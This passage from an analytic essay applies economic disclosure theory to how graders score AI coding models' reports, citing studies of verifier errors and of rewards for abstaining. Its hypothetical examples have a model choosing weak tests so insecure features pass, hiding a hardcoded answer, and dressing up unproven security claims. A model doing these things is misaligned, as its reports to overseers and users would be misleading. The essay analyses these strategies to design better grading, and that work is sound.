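A complete record of the coding model's commands has the same effect as this law. It shows that the model never tried a large file, so the grader has no reason to suspect a hidden failure. The record makes it hard to conceal a shortcut, but it also lets the model safely use ignorance as an excuse when it hasn't tested a feature. A grader can take away that excuse by scoring an untested feature as if it had failed, or by running the test itself.

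The sender may also run a weaker test than it could. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who secretly chooses how much to learn before reporting. Suppose that 30 of every 100 upload features are secure, and that the grader approves a feature if it is at least 60% likely to be secure. A thorough test would pass only the 30 secure features. A weaker test passes those 30 plus 20 of the 70 insecure ones. Of the 50 features that pass, 60% are secure, so the grader approves all 50. The coding model can therefore get 20 insecure features approved while reporting every result and describing the test accurately.

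Escudé proves that the sender can influence the grader only by choosing what to discover, as long as it can prove some news that is better than what the grader believed at the start. The grader then learns everything the sender discovered. If the sender can't prove any such news, its best equilibrium is one in which it learns nothing and conveys nothing.

Being able to run further tests in secret can force the sender to choose a more rigorous test. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives the example of a professor who wants a pay rise and a dean who wants evidence that the professor's research is good. If the dean can see which tests the professor runs, the professor's best choice is one that three eighths of weak researchers would pass. If the professor can run more tests in private, the dean suspects that he tried a harder one, failed it and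 reported only the easy pass. To overcome this suspicion, the professor has to choose a test that only one in sixteen weak researchers would pass.

Escudé also concludes that the best arrangement for the grader is to make only conclusive good news provable, so that a result that merely makes a feature more likely to be secure earns no credit. The sender then gains nothing from the weak test and does best by learning the truth and reporting it. But this requires a conclusive test, and none exists for the coding model's security judgement, so a grader that followed this advice would never give credit for that judgement, however well founded it was.

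## The view that only easily checked claims survive

So far, each sender has had one thing to prove. The coding model's report covers several matters, and according to the conjecture, which ones stay in depends on how easy they are to prove. No published paper seems to derive this conjecture, so the two calculations below are illustrations based on textbook assumptions, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

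The premise that some claims are easier to check than others is well supported. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well language models solve problems with how well they check solutions. Solutions to Sudoku puzzles and several sets of mathematics problems were easier to check than the difficulty of the problems would suggest. For factual recall, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

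### A separate cost for each claim

When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proof costs c, senders disclose only if their quality is above 2c. Suppose the grader scores each matter in a report separately, and the same formula applies to each matter, with its own value of c. The costs below are invented.

| Matter | Cost of proof | Lowest value worth proving | Share of senders who disclose | Value the grader gives silence |
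|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Large files | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Security | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 |

If a hundred senders each know all three values, they disclose 110 of the 300 values, and 90 of those are test results. A sender discloses a poor test result of 0.2 but omits a good large-file result of 0.75. Whether senders disclose a value therefore depends on how easily they can prove it as well as on how high it is.

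This result is weaker than the conjecture that only easily checked claims survive. Disclosure falls steadily as the cost of proof rises, and a kind of claim disappears completely only when proving it costs half of the total possible gain. Easily proved claims don't always survive either, since the worst tenth of test results also go unreported.

The grader in this calculation already draws every inference it can from what is missing, as the last column shows. It takes silence about the tests as a sign of near-total failure but learns nothing from silence about security.

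A more effective reply is that the grader can pay for the checking. If the developer tests large files itself and the sender's cost falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the share of senders who disclose rises from 20% to 90%. This works as long as someone can afford the checks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the checks to become harder to afford. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling fast, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They call the resulting difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". They also warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026) of 58 studies of errors by automatic graders, provides some evidence for this. It cites a finding that nine leading judge models together were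 worth only about two independent votes.

Some burdens of checking can't be shifted to someone else. For example, a sender that fears what a check will turn up still fears it when someone else pays.

### A penalty for unconfirmed claims

A fixed-rule grader can produce a sharper result. Suppose it pays 1 point for a claim it confirms, 0 for silence, and −L for a claim it fails to confirm. If the chance of confirmation is p, making the claim earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

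p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the sender gains from stating a claim only if the grader confirms it more than 75% of the time. If the sender is sure of a true claim but the grader confirms it only 60% of the time, stating it earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the sender leaves it out. The sender still includes a false claim that the grader confirms 80% of the time, because it earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

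Changing the penalty doesn't solve this. With L = 1 the bar falls to 0.5 and both statements clear it, and with L = 9 it rises to 0.9 and neither does. No value of L keeps the true statement and removes the false one, because the penalty only moves the bar and the false statement is more likely to pass the check.

The sender's confidence doesn't always help either. If the grader confirms true claims of some kind more often than false ones, a sender who is certain and right has the best chance of confirmation. That chance equals the share of true claims of that kind that the grader confirms. If the share is below the bar, every honest sender stays silent on that kind of claim, however good its grounds, and a whole category of truths goes undisclosed, as the conjecture predicts.

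Existing checkers do differ this much between categories. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs that compare answers with a reference recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. With L = 3, correct answers in mathematics would meet the threshold, but those in general science would not. Another checker rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. In the systems they survey, the model normally has to answer and usually just gets no reward for a rejected answer, so these figures show how uneven checkers are, not that any model has withheld answers.

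Conclusive evidence may not be enough to get a truth accepted. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game log and one independently verified result that together settled whether a scorekeeper was honest. A 72-billion-parameter model caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest one a liar 38% of the time even when nothing suspicious had happened. The models are old and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so a current judge model might do much better. A grader with these error rates would silence honest senders without letting any lies through.

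Other graders make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes automatic checks for AI agents' tasks and compares them with official checks on a set of command-line tasks. The generated checks mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two coding benchmarks in which between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. It notes that a test suite that passes a wrong program once will pass it every time. A model that has found such a program is therefore certain to have it confirmed, and no penalty will deter it. The coding model's hardcoded answer is a falsehood of this sort if the grader checks only whether the tests pass.

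An imperfect grader doesn't necessarily distort what a model learns to say. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while the damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't learn to exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that models trained with inexpensive graders can score nearly as well as those trained with the best grader tested, although very weak graders can do harm. But an overall score can stay high while a model drops one category of claim, so this is only indirect evidence against the conjecture.

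Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what a developer observes during this kind of training generally isn't enough to identify the wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. Their solution is to audit some answers separately and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, even partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

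Another reply is that a grader shouldn't treat a claim it can't confirm as false. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes an encyclopedia from a language model's own knowledge, instructs its fact-checking model to distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from claims that it doesn't address. If the grader gives unaddressed claims zero points, and the evidence never refutes the true claim in the example, stating that claim earns 0.6 points on average, so the sender keeps it. But the sender can then also bluff without penalty about anything the evidence doesn't cover.

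The coding model's security judgement still receives at most zero reward under this rule. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about training on such one-sided checks, which can show that an answer is wrong but can't certify that it is right.

### Neglecting what nobody measures

Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

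The paper shows when such fears are justified, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. He is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it. If he puts no effort into what she can't measure, the job is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time. So she does best to pay a fixed wage and tell him how to divide his effort.

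The builder in this example neglects courtesy because attention is limited. The same applies to a report only if its claims compete for something, such as space under a length limit or the model's effort in investigating them. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive when tasks support each other. For example, a coding model that writes extra tests to earn points may find a security hole in the process.

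A fixed wage has a fairly close counterpart in training. Many training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to every score cancels out. If the developer gives the security judgement the same score whatever the model concludes, training does not directly change how the model judges security, and the model may keep whatever candour it had before. This assumes the model had some candour to begin with, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it.

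Their other remedy is to divide the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives, and another person everything else. A developer could grade one model on its evidence about the tests, and get the security judgement from a second model without grading that model on evidence.

### Omission, generalities and false proof

Senders have options besides omitting a truth that is hard to prove. Suppose L is again 3, and a judge model would accept a plain statement of the coding model's security judgement 60% of the time.

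The coding model could omit the judgement and score zero. It could also replace the judgement with a safe generality, such as "the upload feature includes security checks". If the judge accepts this 98% of the time, the expected score is 0.92. Or the model could present the judgement as proven by attaching the log of ten failed attacks and writing "security verified". If this raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 80%, the expected score rises from −0.6 to 0.2. The generality has the highest expected score of these options, although it gives the user almost no information.

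The three responses do different kinds of harm. An omission leaves a gap that a careful reader might notice. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that even when AI debaters lead a judge to the correct verdict, they can choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A generality hides the gap by filling it, and at the extreme it may contain nothing to check. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard AI-written misinformation is to check, instructs its judge model that pure opinion and vague rhetoric contain no specific false claims and so give a fact-checker nothing to do.

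Dressing up is the only one of the three that involves a lie, and the lie is about the evidence. Graders can be vulnerable to it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI companies have a similar incentive to offer users signs of trustworthiness, such as fluency and confidence, instead of evidence, which leaves users to do the checking. Raising L makes dressing up less rewarding, but it also gives the model more reason to omit the judgement or retreat to a generality.

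*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) is the closest experimental test. Five language models played senders and receivers in games about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and each claim it made reduced its payoff. The receiver could make only a few checks before estimating all the facts. If a fully reliable check contradicted a claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion.

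In one version, tested with a single pair of models, the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead, which supports the prediction that stricter checking leads to omission. Despite these omissions, the receiver's estimates were more accurate than in the versions with limited checking or none.

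The results give less support to the idea that only checkable claims survive. In the 12-fact games with limited checking, three of the five senders misstated uncheckable facts more than checkable ones. For GPT-5 mini, the average misstatement, weighted by importance, was 0.21 for uncheckable facts and 0.04 for checkable ones. Nobody could catch these exaggerations, so the senders had no reason to drop them. The conjecture seems to hold only if the grader penalises, or at least ignores, unconfirmed claims. Mahmud and colleagues also told the senders to maximise their payoff through persuasion, and models may behave differently when asked for an honest report.

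The same games only weakly support the reply that graders will punish omissions. In the 24-fact version, at least three of the five receivers estimated missing facts at about the average they would have assumed anyway. Some leniency is reasonable when senders must give something up to make each claim, but these receivers were far from assuming the worst. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most and was one of the less persuasive senders. Mahmud and colleagues attribute its low persuasiveness to the pessimism and scepticism its silence caused. But its justifications also scored only 1.0 out of 5, while the other models scored at least 3.7, so silence may not be the main reason.

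### Believing claims without proof

This view assumes that a claim needs proof to be worth making. Economists have a separate body of theory on talk that nobody can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with the tradition of Grossman and Milgrom, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Much of the theory on unverifiable talk began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which shows that a sender can convey something without proof if its interests are close enough to the receiver's. The sender communicates in broad categories, and under some further assumptions the talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests converge.

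Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the sender wants a grade 0.1 above its true quality. The grader wants to be accurate, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal grade. The sender can then credibly say whether its quality is above or below 0.3. The grader responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the averages of the two groups. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like a grade of 0.4, which is equally far from both grades, so senders on either side have no reason to lie. A sender that wanted only 0.02 more than it deserved could credibly distinguish five ranges of quality, while one that wanted 0.25 more could convey nothing.

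For the coding model, this reply depends on what the developer rewards. If the model's reward is the grade itself, it always benefits from a higher grade, so the grader should ignore its unsupported assurance that the code is secure. The assurance becomes credible if the reward depends on how accurate the grader's final estimate is, because the model then has the same goal as the grader. But to reward accuracy, the developer must eventually find out whether the code was secure, so it still needs some evidence, though not with each report.

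Late evidence can inform a model's reputation in the same way. Suppose the developer keeps a record of a model's security judgements, and 95 of the last 100 have held up. The model can't prove the next one, but the record gives the grader a reason to believe it, and the model has a reason to admit doubt if a false assurance would damage its standing. The track record turns many unprovable claims into one that is easy to check. But it is only as good as the developer's knowledge of past failures, because a judgement that missed a security hole counts as a success until someone finds the hole.

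## The view that the scoring rule decides the outcome

A fourth view is that the grader can choose how to score silence, so neither full disclosure nor the survival of only the easiest claims is inevitable.

If the grader in the five-quality example gives silence a 3 regardless of who stays silent, senders with a 4 or a 5 gain by disclosing. Their disclosure doesn't lower the score for silence, so the unraveling stops there. With the same senders and evidence, every sender above 1 would gain by disclosing if silence scored a 1, and none would if it scored a 5.

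The score given to silence also affects accuracy. If silence scores 3, a sender with a 1 gets two points too many and a sender with a 2 gets one too many, while if silence scores 1, every grade is right. The harshest score is the most accurate here only because every sender has free proof. It can do a lot of damage when some senders have no proof or don't know the answer.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

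Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply this view to questions that a language model may be unable to answer. They argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because developers give them no credit for abstaining. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, before any grading, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They show that the model will then produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. One can turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If that classifier can't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model must also generate false ones, at roughly twice the classifier's error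 rate or more. For facts that follow no pattern, the model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with no information about someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date, and zero by abstaining. However low the model's confidence, some answer has a chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

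Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That credit is small. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4 out of 10, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

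Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the models' ranking depends on the scoring rule. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with a net score of about −5 per hundred questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

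The researchers then gave both models a short instruction saying that only correct answers would count and that they should never abstain. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Because the instruction told the models what to do as well as how they would be scored, the result doesn't show that GPT-5-mini inferred from the scoring rule that it should stop abstaining.

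### Stating what an error costs

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. With a penalty of L, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as for unconfirmed claims in the previous section. Kalai and colleagues point out that rewarding abstention has the same effect. The grader can give 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error, where t = L/(1 + L), instead of 1, 0 and −L.

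With L = 3, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores under the second rule, so the two rules always favour the same choice. At 80% confidence, the expected scores for answering and abstaining are 0.8 and 0.75 under the first rule, and 0.2 and 0 under the second.

Graders have usually applied such penalties after the model has answered, so the model couldn't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, a question that states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

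An experiment tested whether open rubrics would change which system a developer prefers. Four models, all now superseded, answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Same, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, rubric stated | Same, with safeguard |
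|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it every time, but would adopt it for all four with a stated penalty of 1. It also helped at stated penalties of 0, 3 and 9. The result at 0 is weak evidence about abstention, because at that penalty the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

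Stating the penalty raised scores even without the safeguard. When the scoring rule deducted a point for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 if the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 if it did. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have scored zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A sender that overestimates its chance of being right can therefore keep answering even when silence would score higher. The experiment changed only the instructions, and training a model on such scores might correct its overconfidence.

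### Scoring a stated probability

A grader can ask the sender for a probability instead of making it choose between a flat answer and silence. The grader can then apply a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the sender its best expected score for reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

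Suppose the coding model is 70% sure that its upload feature is secure. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims to be certain, it scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30. If it hedges and reports 0.5, it scores 0.25 either way. In general, a sender that believes p and reports r expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Nothing the sender says changes the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p.

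The grader still has to decide how to score silence. It could treat a missing probability as a report of 0.5. The coding model would then score 0.04 worse by staying silent, as would a model that believed the chance was 30%. Only a model that believed the chance was exactly 50% would lose nothing by staying silent. A proper scoring rule can therefore give the model a reason to disclose its security judgement, even though no one can prove that judgement when the model writes its report. This is a serious problem for the conjecture, at least where the grader eventually learns the outcome.

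The developer doesn't need to learn every outcome. If it thoroughly audits one feature in ten, chosen at random, and scores only those, an honest report is still the best one. That changes when bad outcomes are harder to notice than good ones. Suppose that half of all insecure features never suffer a break-in, and that the developer counts them as secure. The coding model's feature then has a 70% chance of being secure and a 15% chance of being insecure without anyone noticing, so the report with the best expected score is 0.85 rather than 0.7, and the rule would train the model to predict what the developer will find out.

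Scoring a model's stated confidence also doesn't reward it for knowing the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error, because its confidence would match how often it is right. Its Brier score would be perfect too. To reward knowledge, a developer would have to score the answers as well as the confidence.

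### When a rule does no better than inference

A fixed-rule grader can give silence any score, but one that aims for accurate grades may choose the same score as an inferring grader. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows when this happens.

In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't fake it.

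If the dean decides on the salary after seeing the evidence, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence pretend to have none. The silent group then contains two professors worth 60 for every one worth 30, so the dean pays each of them 50.

Suppose the dean can announce a binding pay scale in advance. Paying 30 for silence would remove the reward for hiding bad evidence, but it would underpay half of all professors by 30. Paying 60 would be right for that half but would overpay the concealers by 30. A salary of 50 is the best possible, with an average squared error of 150, compared with 450 at 30 and 225 at 60. Paying a premium for bad evidence wouldn't help either, because the dean would be paying more to the professors who are worth less.

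But he could promise to pay 50 for bad evidence as well as for silence. Salaries would be the same, but professors with rejected papers would have no reason to hide them. A dean who cares only about salaries would gain nothing from this. An AI developer who wants to hear about a hardcoded answer so they can fix it might value it a great deal, which is part of the case for rewarding confessions separately.

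The general theorem needs one more assumption, because such games can have several equilibria. Suppose that a few of the professors with an accepted paper also have a rejected one. In one equilibrium, no professor shows anything and the dean pays everyone the average of 60. If a professor showed an acceptance letter, the dean would suspect that he was hiding a rejection. Hart and colleagues exclude this equilibrium by assuming that senders are *truth-leaning*, which means that they reveal everything when they would do equally well by hiding something, and that there is always a tiny chance that they reveal everything anyway. If a professor then unexpectedly shows only an acceptance letter, he must have nothing to hide, and the dean should pay him accordingly, which breaks the equilibrium.

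With this assumption, Hart and colleagues prove that the game without commitment has only one possible outcome, which is the same as under the best rule a grader could announce in advance. The same reasoning stopped the dean from paying a premium. A sender hides evidence to pass for someone better, and the grader can stop this only by rewarding the worse sender at least as much as the better one.

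Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him, which amounts to a fixed rule for scoring silence. They conclude that courts should let juries count silence against a defendant, since the best rule would include such inferences. Their model covers only how well punishment matches guilt, so it leaves out other purposes of the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

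Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, reach the same outcomes without assuming that self-interested senders lean towards the truth. They reject an equilibrium if some group of senders could announce a joint change of plan that would benefit every member and that nobody outside the group would be both able and willing to join. In the example where every professor gets 60, those with an accepted paper could announce that they will all show it. Only they can do so, and they are worth 90 on average even counting those who are hiding a rejection, so the equilibrium fails the test. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning outcome in an evidence game passes and that, barring exact ties between the payoffs of different groups, no other outcome does.

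The result depends on what senders want. In another of their examples, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter, and can reveal this or say nothing. The voter gets 1 for electing the better challenger, 0 for the worse one and 0.9 for keeping the incumbent. If he says nothing, she has no idea which challenger is better and keeps him. She could get the truth out of him only by treating silence as a sign that, say, the right-wing challenger is better. But he has the same reason to be silent in either case, so that inference would be baseless, and only silence passes the test. If she could commit to electing the right-wing challenger whenever he was silent, she wouldn't need the inference, and he would lose whether he spoke or not.

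Pass marks cause a different problem. According to *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020), a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the grader has only a limited set of responses, such as pass or fail.

People also don't behave quite as the theorem assumes. In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, Osun and Ozbay ran a simple evidence game in the laboratory and found that commitment changed the outcome, which they explain by an aversion to lying. According to a summary published by the consulting firm Bates White, commitment helped the graders judge senders more accurately.

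The dean's problem shows how this could happen. Suppose professors with bad evidence would give up 10 of salary to avoid hiding it. A dean who sets salaries afterwards pays only 30 for bad evidence and 50 for silence, so the professors still hide it. A dean who commits to paying about 43 for bad evidence and 53 for silence gets them to reveal it, and the average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. If training has made a language model somewhat reluctant to conceal things, a developer could do the same by promising to mark admissions down less than they deserve.

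### A grader that can check only one claim

Evidence games assume that a sender can show everything it has. The lecture slides *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2023) call this assumption "normality" and describe it informally as the absence of costs and time limits on presenting evidence. The assumption fails when the judge is a model with a short context or a reviewer with ten minutes. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein studied such a case in 2004, in which a listener must accept or reject a request and can check only one of the facts that matter.

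Suppose a programming task has two parts, whose qualities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The grader wants to approve the work if the two qualities add up to at least 1, but has time to check only one part. If it picks that part in advance and approves the work when the part scores at least 0.5, it will be wrong a quarter of the time.

The grader could instead let the coding model choose which part to show. The model will always show the better one, so a bar of 0.5 is now too lenient. At that bar the grader is again wrong a quarter of the time, and every mistake is an undeserved approval. With a bar of T, where T is at least 0.5, the share of undeserved approvals is (1 − T)² and the share of undeserved rejections is (2T − 1)²/2. The total is smallest at T = 2/3, where the grader is wrong one time in six. Work whose parts have qualities of 0.9 and 0 still wrongly passes,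 and work with 0.6 and 0.6 still wrongly fails.

An inferring grader would arrive at the same bar without announcing a rule. If the model shows a part with quality v, the grader knows that the other part lies between 0 and v. The chance that the other part brings the total to at least 1 is (2v − 1)/v, which equals one half when v is 2/3. This agrees with a general result that Hart and colleagues attribute to Glazer and Rubinstein, that the best rule is also the outcome of some equilibrium without commitment. There may also be worse equilibria, so announcing the rule can still help exclude them.

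The model never reports on its weaker part under the best scoring rule. No score for silence could change this, because the limit comes from what the grader can check. Like Milgrom's salesman, though, the model chooses what to report by its quality rather than by how easy it is to check.

### What the grader has to know

Scoring abstentions sensibly requires knowing how much a wrong answer and an abstention are worth. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive value of L, the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, fits that ranking, so the confidence required to answer could be anywhere from just above 0% to just below 100%. If a right answer saves a user $100 and a wrong one costs $300, compared with no answer, then L is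 3 and the required confidence is 75%. If the user would catch a mistake at once and lose only $10, the required confidence is about 9%.

The same question can also have different stakes for different people. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) use a birthday as an example in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes to an MIT lecture. Getting the date wrong is usually harmless, but it could be very serious if a hospital needs it to verify a patient's treatment. The coding model's security judgement is similar, since a break-in matters far more on a site that holds medical records than on one for sharing holiday photos. An open rubric lets whoever writes the question set the penalty for a wrong answer, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one. A benchmark that uses several penalties can test whether a model responds to stated stakes, but not whether it would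 recognise the stakes unprompted.

The right reward for silence also depends on who is silent. The dean's salary of 50 was right when half of all professors had no evidence. Suppose better record-keeping cuts that group from 50% to 10% of professors, while those with bad evidence remain at 25%. Silence is then worth only about 39, so the dean would reward concealment by continuing to pay 50. The mix of silent reports also changes during training, so a developer would have to keep correcting the score, which is much the same as what an inferring grader does.

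Abstentions are the easiest kind of silence to score because they respond to a question the grader asked, while omissions are harder. If the grader offered 0.75 of a point for every gap the coding model admitted, the model could earn points by listing hundreds of trivial things it hadn't tested. To avoid rewarding these, the grader needs its own list of what the report should cover, and a fixed rule can't score the omission of anything that nobody thought to list.

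## Do graders treat silence as bad news?

Full disclosure depends on a sceptical grader. Economists can test whether people are sceptical enough by paying them to play the disclosure game.

### Guessing a secret number

Jin and colleagues ran the game with five qualities in a laboratory at Harvard Business School and published the results in 2021. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver, who acted as the grader, and showed only the sender a number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the exact number or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. Both knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. The 324 subjects each played 45 rounds, for a total of 7,290 pairings.

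Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, and senders with a 3 did so more than 80% of the time. Senders with a 2 reported it only 44.5% of the time, and senders with a 1 did so 11% of the time. In the theory, every sender with a number above 1 reports it.

Receivers who got no feedback treated silence as bad news, but they underestimated how bad it was. When the sender was silent, they guessed about 2.25 on average. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, and one who trusted the theory would have guessed 1. The theoretical guess would have been too low, because many senders hid a 2 or a 3, and the unreported numbers averaged about 1.75. Receivers therefore went about 60% of the way from inferring nothing to guessing correctly.

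Receivers made the same mistake when 84 other subjects played with the numbers 1 to 10 instead of only five numbers. After silence, they guessed 3.42 on average, while the true average was 2.62. The mistake doesn't seem to have come from a lack of effort. In ordinary rounds, one group of receivers fell 10.5% short of the best payoff they could have expected. With stakes ten times as high, they fell 9.3% short, which is not a significant difference. Receivers who had also played as senders guessed about the same as those who had not.

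After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often they thought senders had reported each number. Receivers without feedback estimated that senders had reported a 2 about 27% of the time, but the actual rate was about 42%. They therefore thought more of the silent senders had 2s than really did, and took silence as a less bad sign than it was.

### Why withholding paid

Reporting a 3 brought a guess of about 3, while silence brought 2.25, so the few senders who hid a 3 were making a mistake. Senders with a 1 gained a lot from silence. For senders with a 2, the choice was surprisingly close. Some receivers guessed above the reported number, through confusion or perhaps generosity, so reporting a 2 brought an average guess of about 2.2. Without feedback, silence beat that by only 0.04, which may be why senders with a 2 were so divided.

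Senders in fixed roles estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, close to the true figure of 2.24. More than 85% of all senders' choices were consistent with their own estimates. Jin and colleagues point out that subjects from the same pool were sophisticated as senders and naive as receivers.

The average guess also hides large differences between people. Jin and colleagues fitted a model in which each receiver's beliefs about silence lie somewhere between correct and completely naive, and most individuals were close to one end or the other. Suppose half of receivers always guess 3 after silence and the other half guess the true average of the silent group. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, that true average is 1.5 and the average guess is 2.25, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. If fewer than a third of receivers were naive, the average guess would be below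 2, senders with a 2 would report, and the unraveling would finish. A sender who doesn't know which kind of grader it will meet can therefore benefit from silence even when half of all graders are sceptical.

### Learning from mistakes

A third group of 90 subjects received feedback after every round, including the secret number and their own earnings. Over the whole session, their guesses after silence averaged 1.90, while the true average was 1.68. Most of the improvement came late in the session, as the table shows.

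| Group | Guess after silence, rounds 1–15 | True average | Guess after silence, rounds 31–45 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
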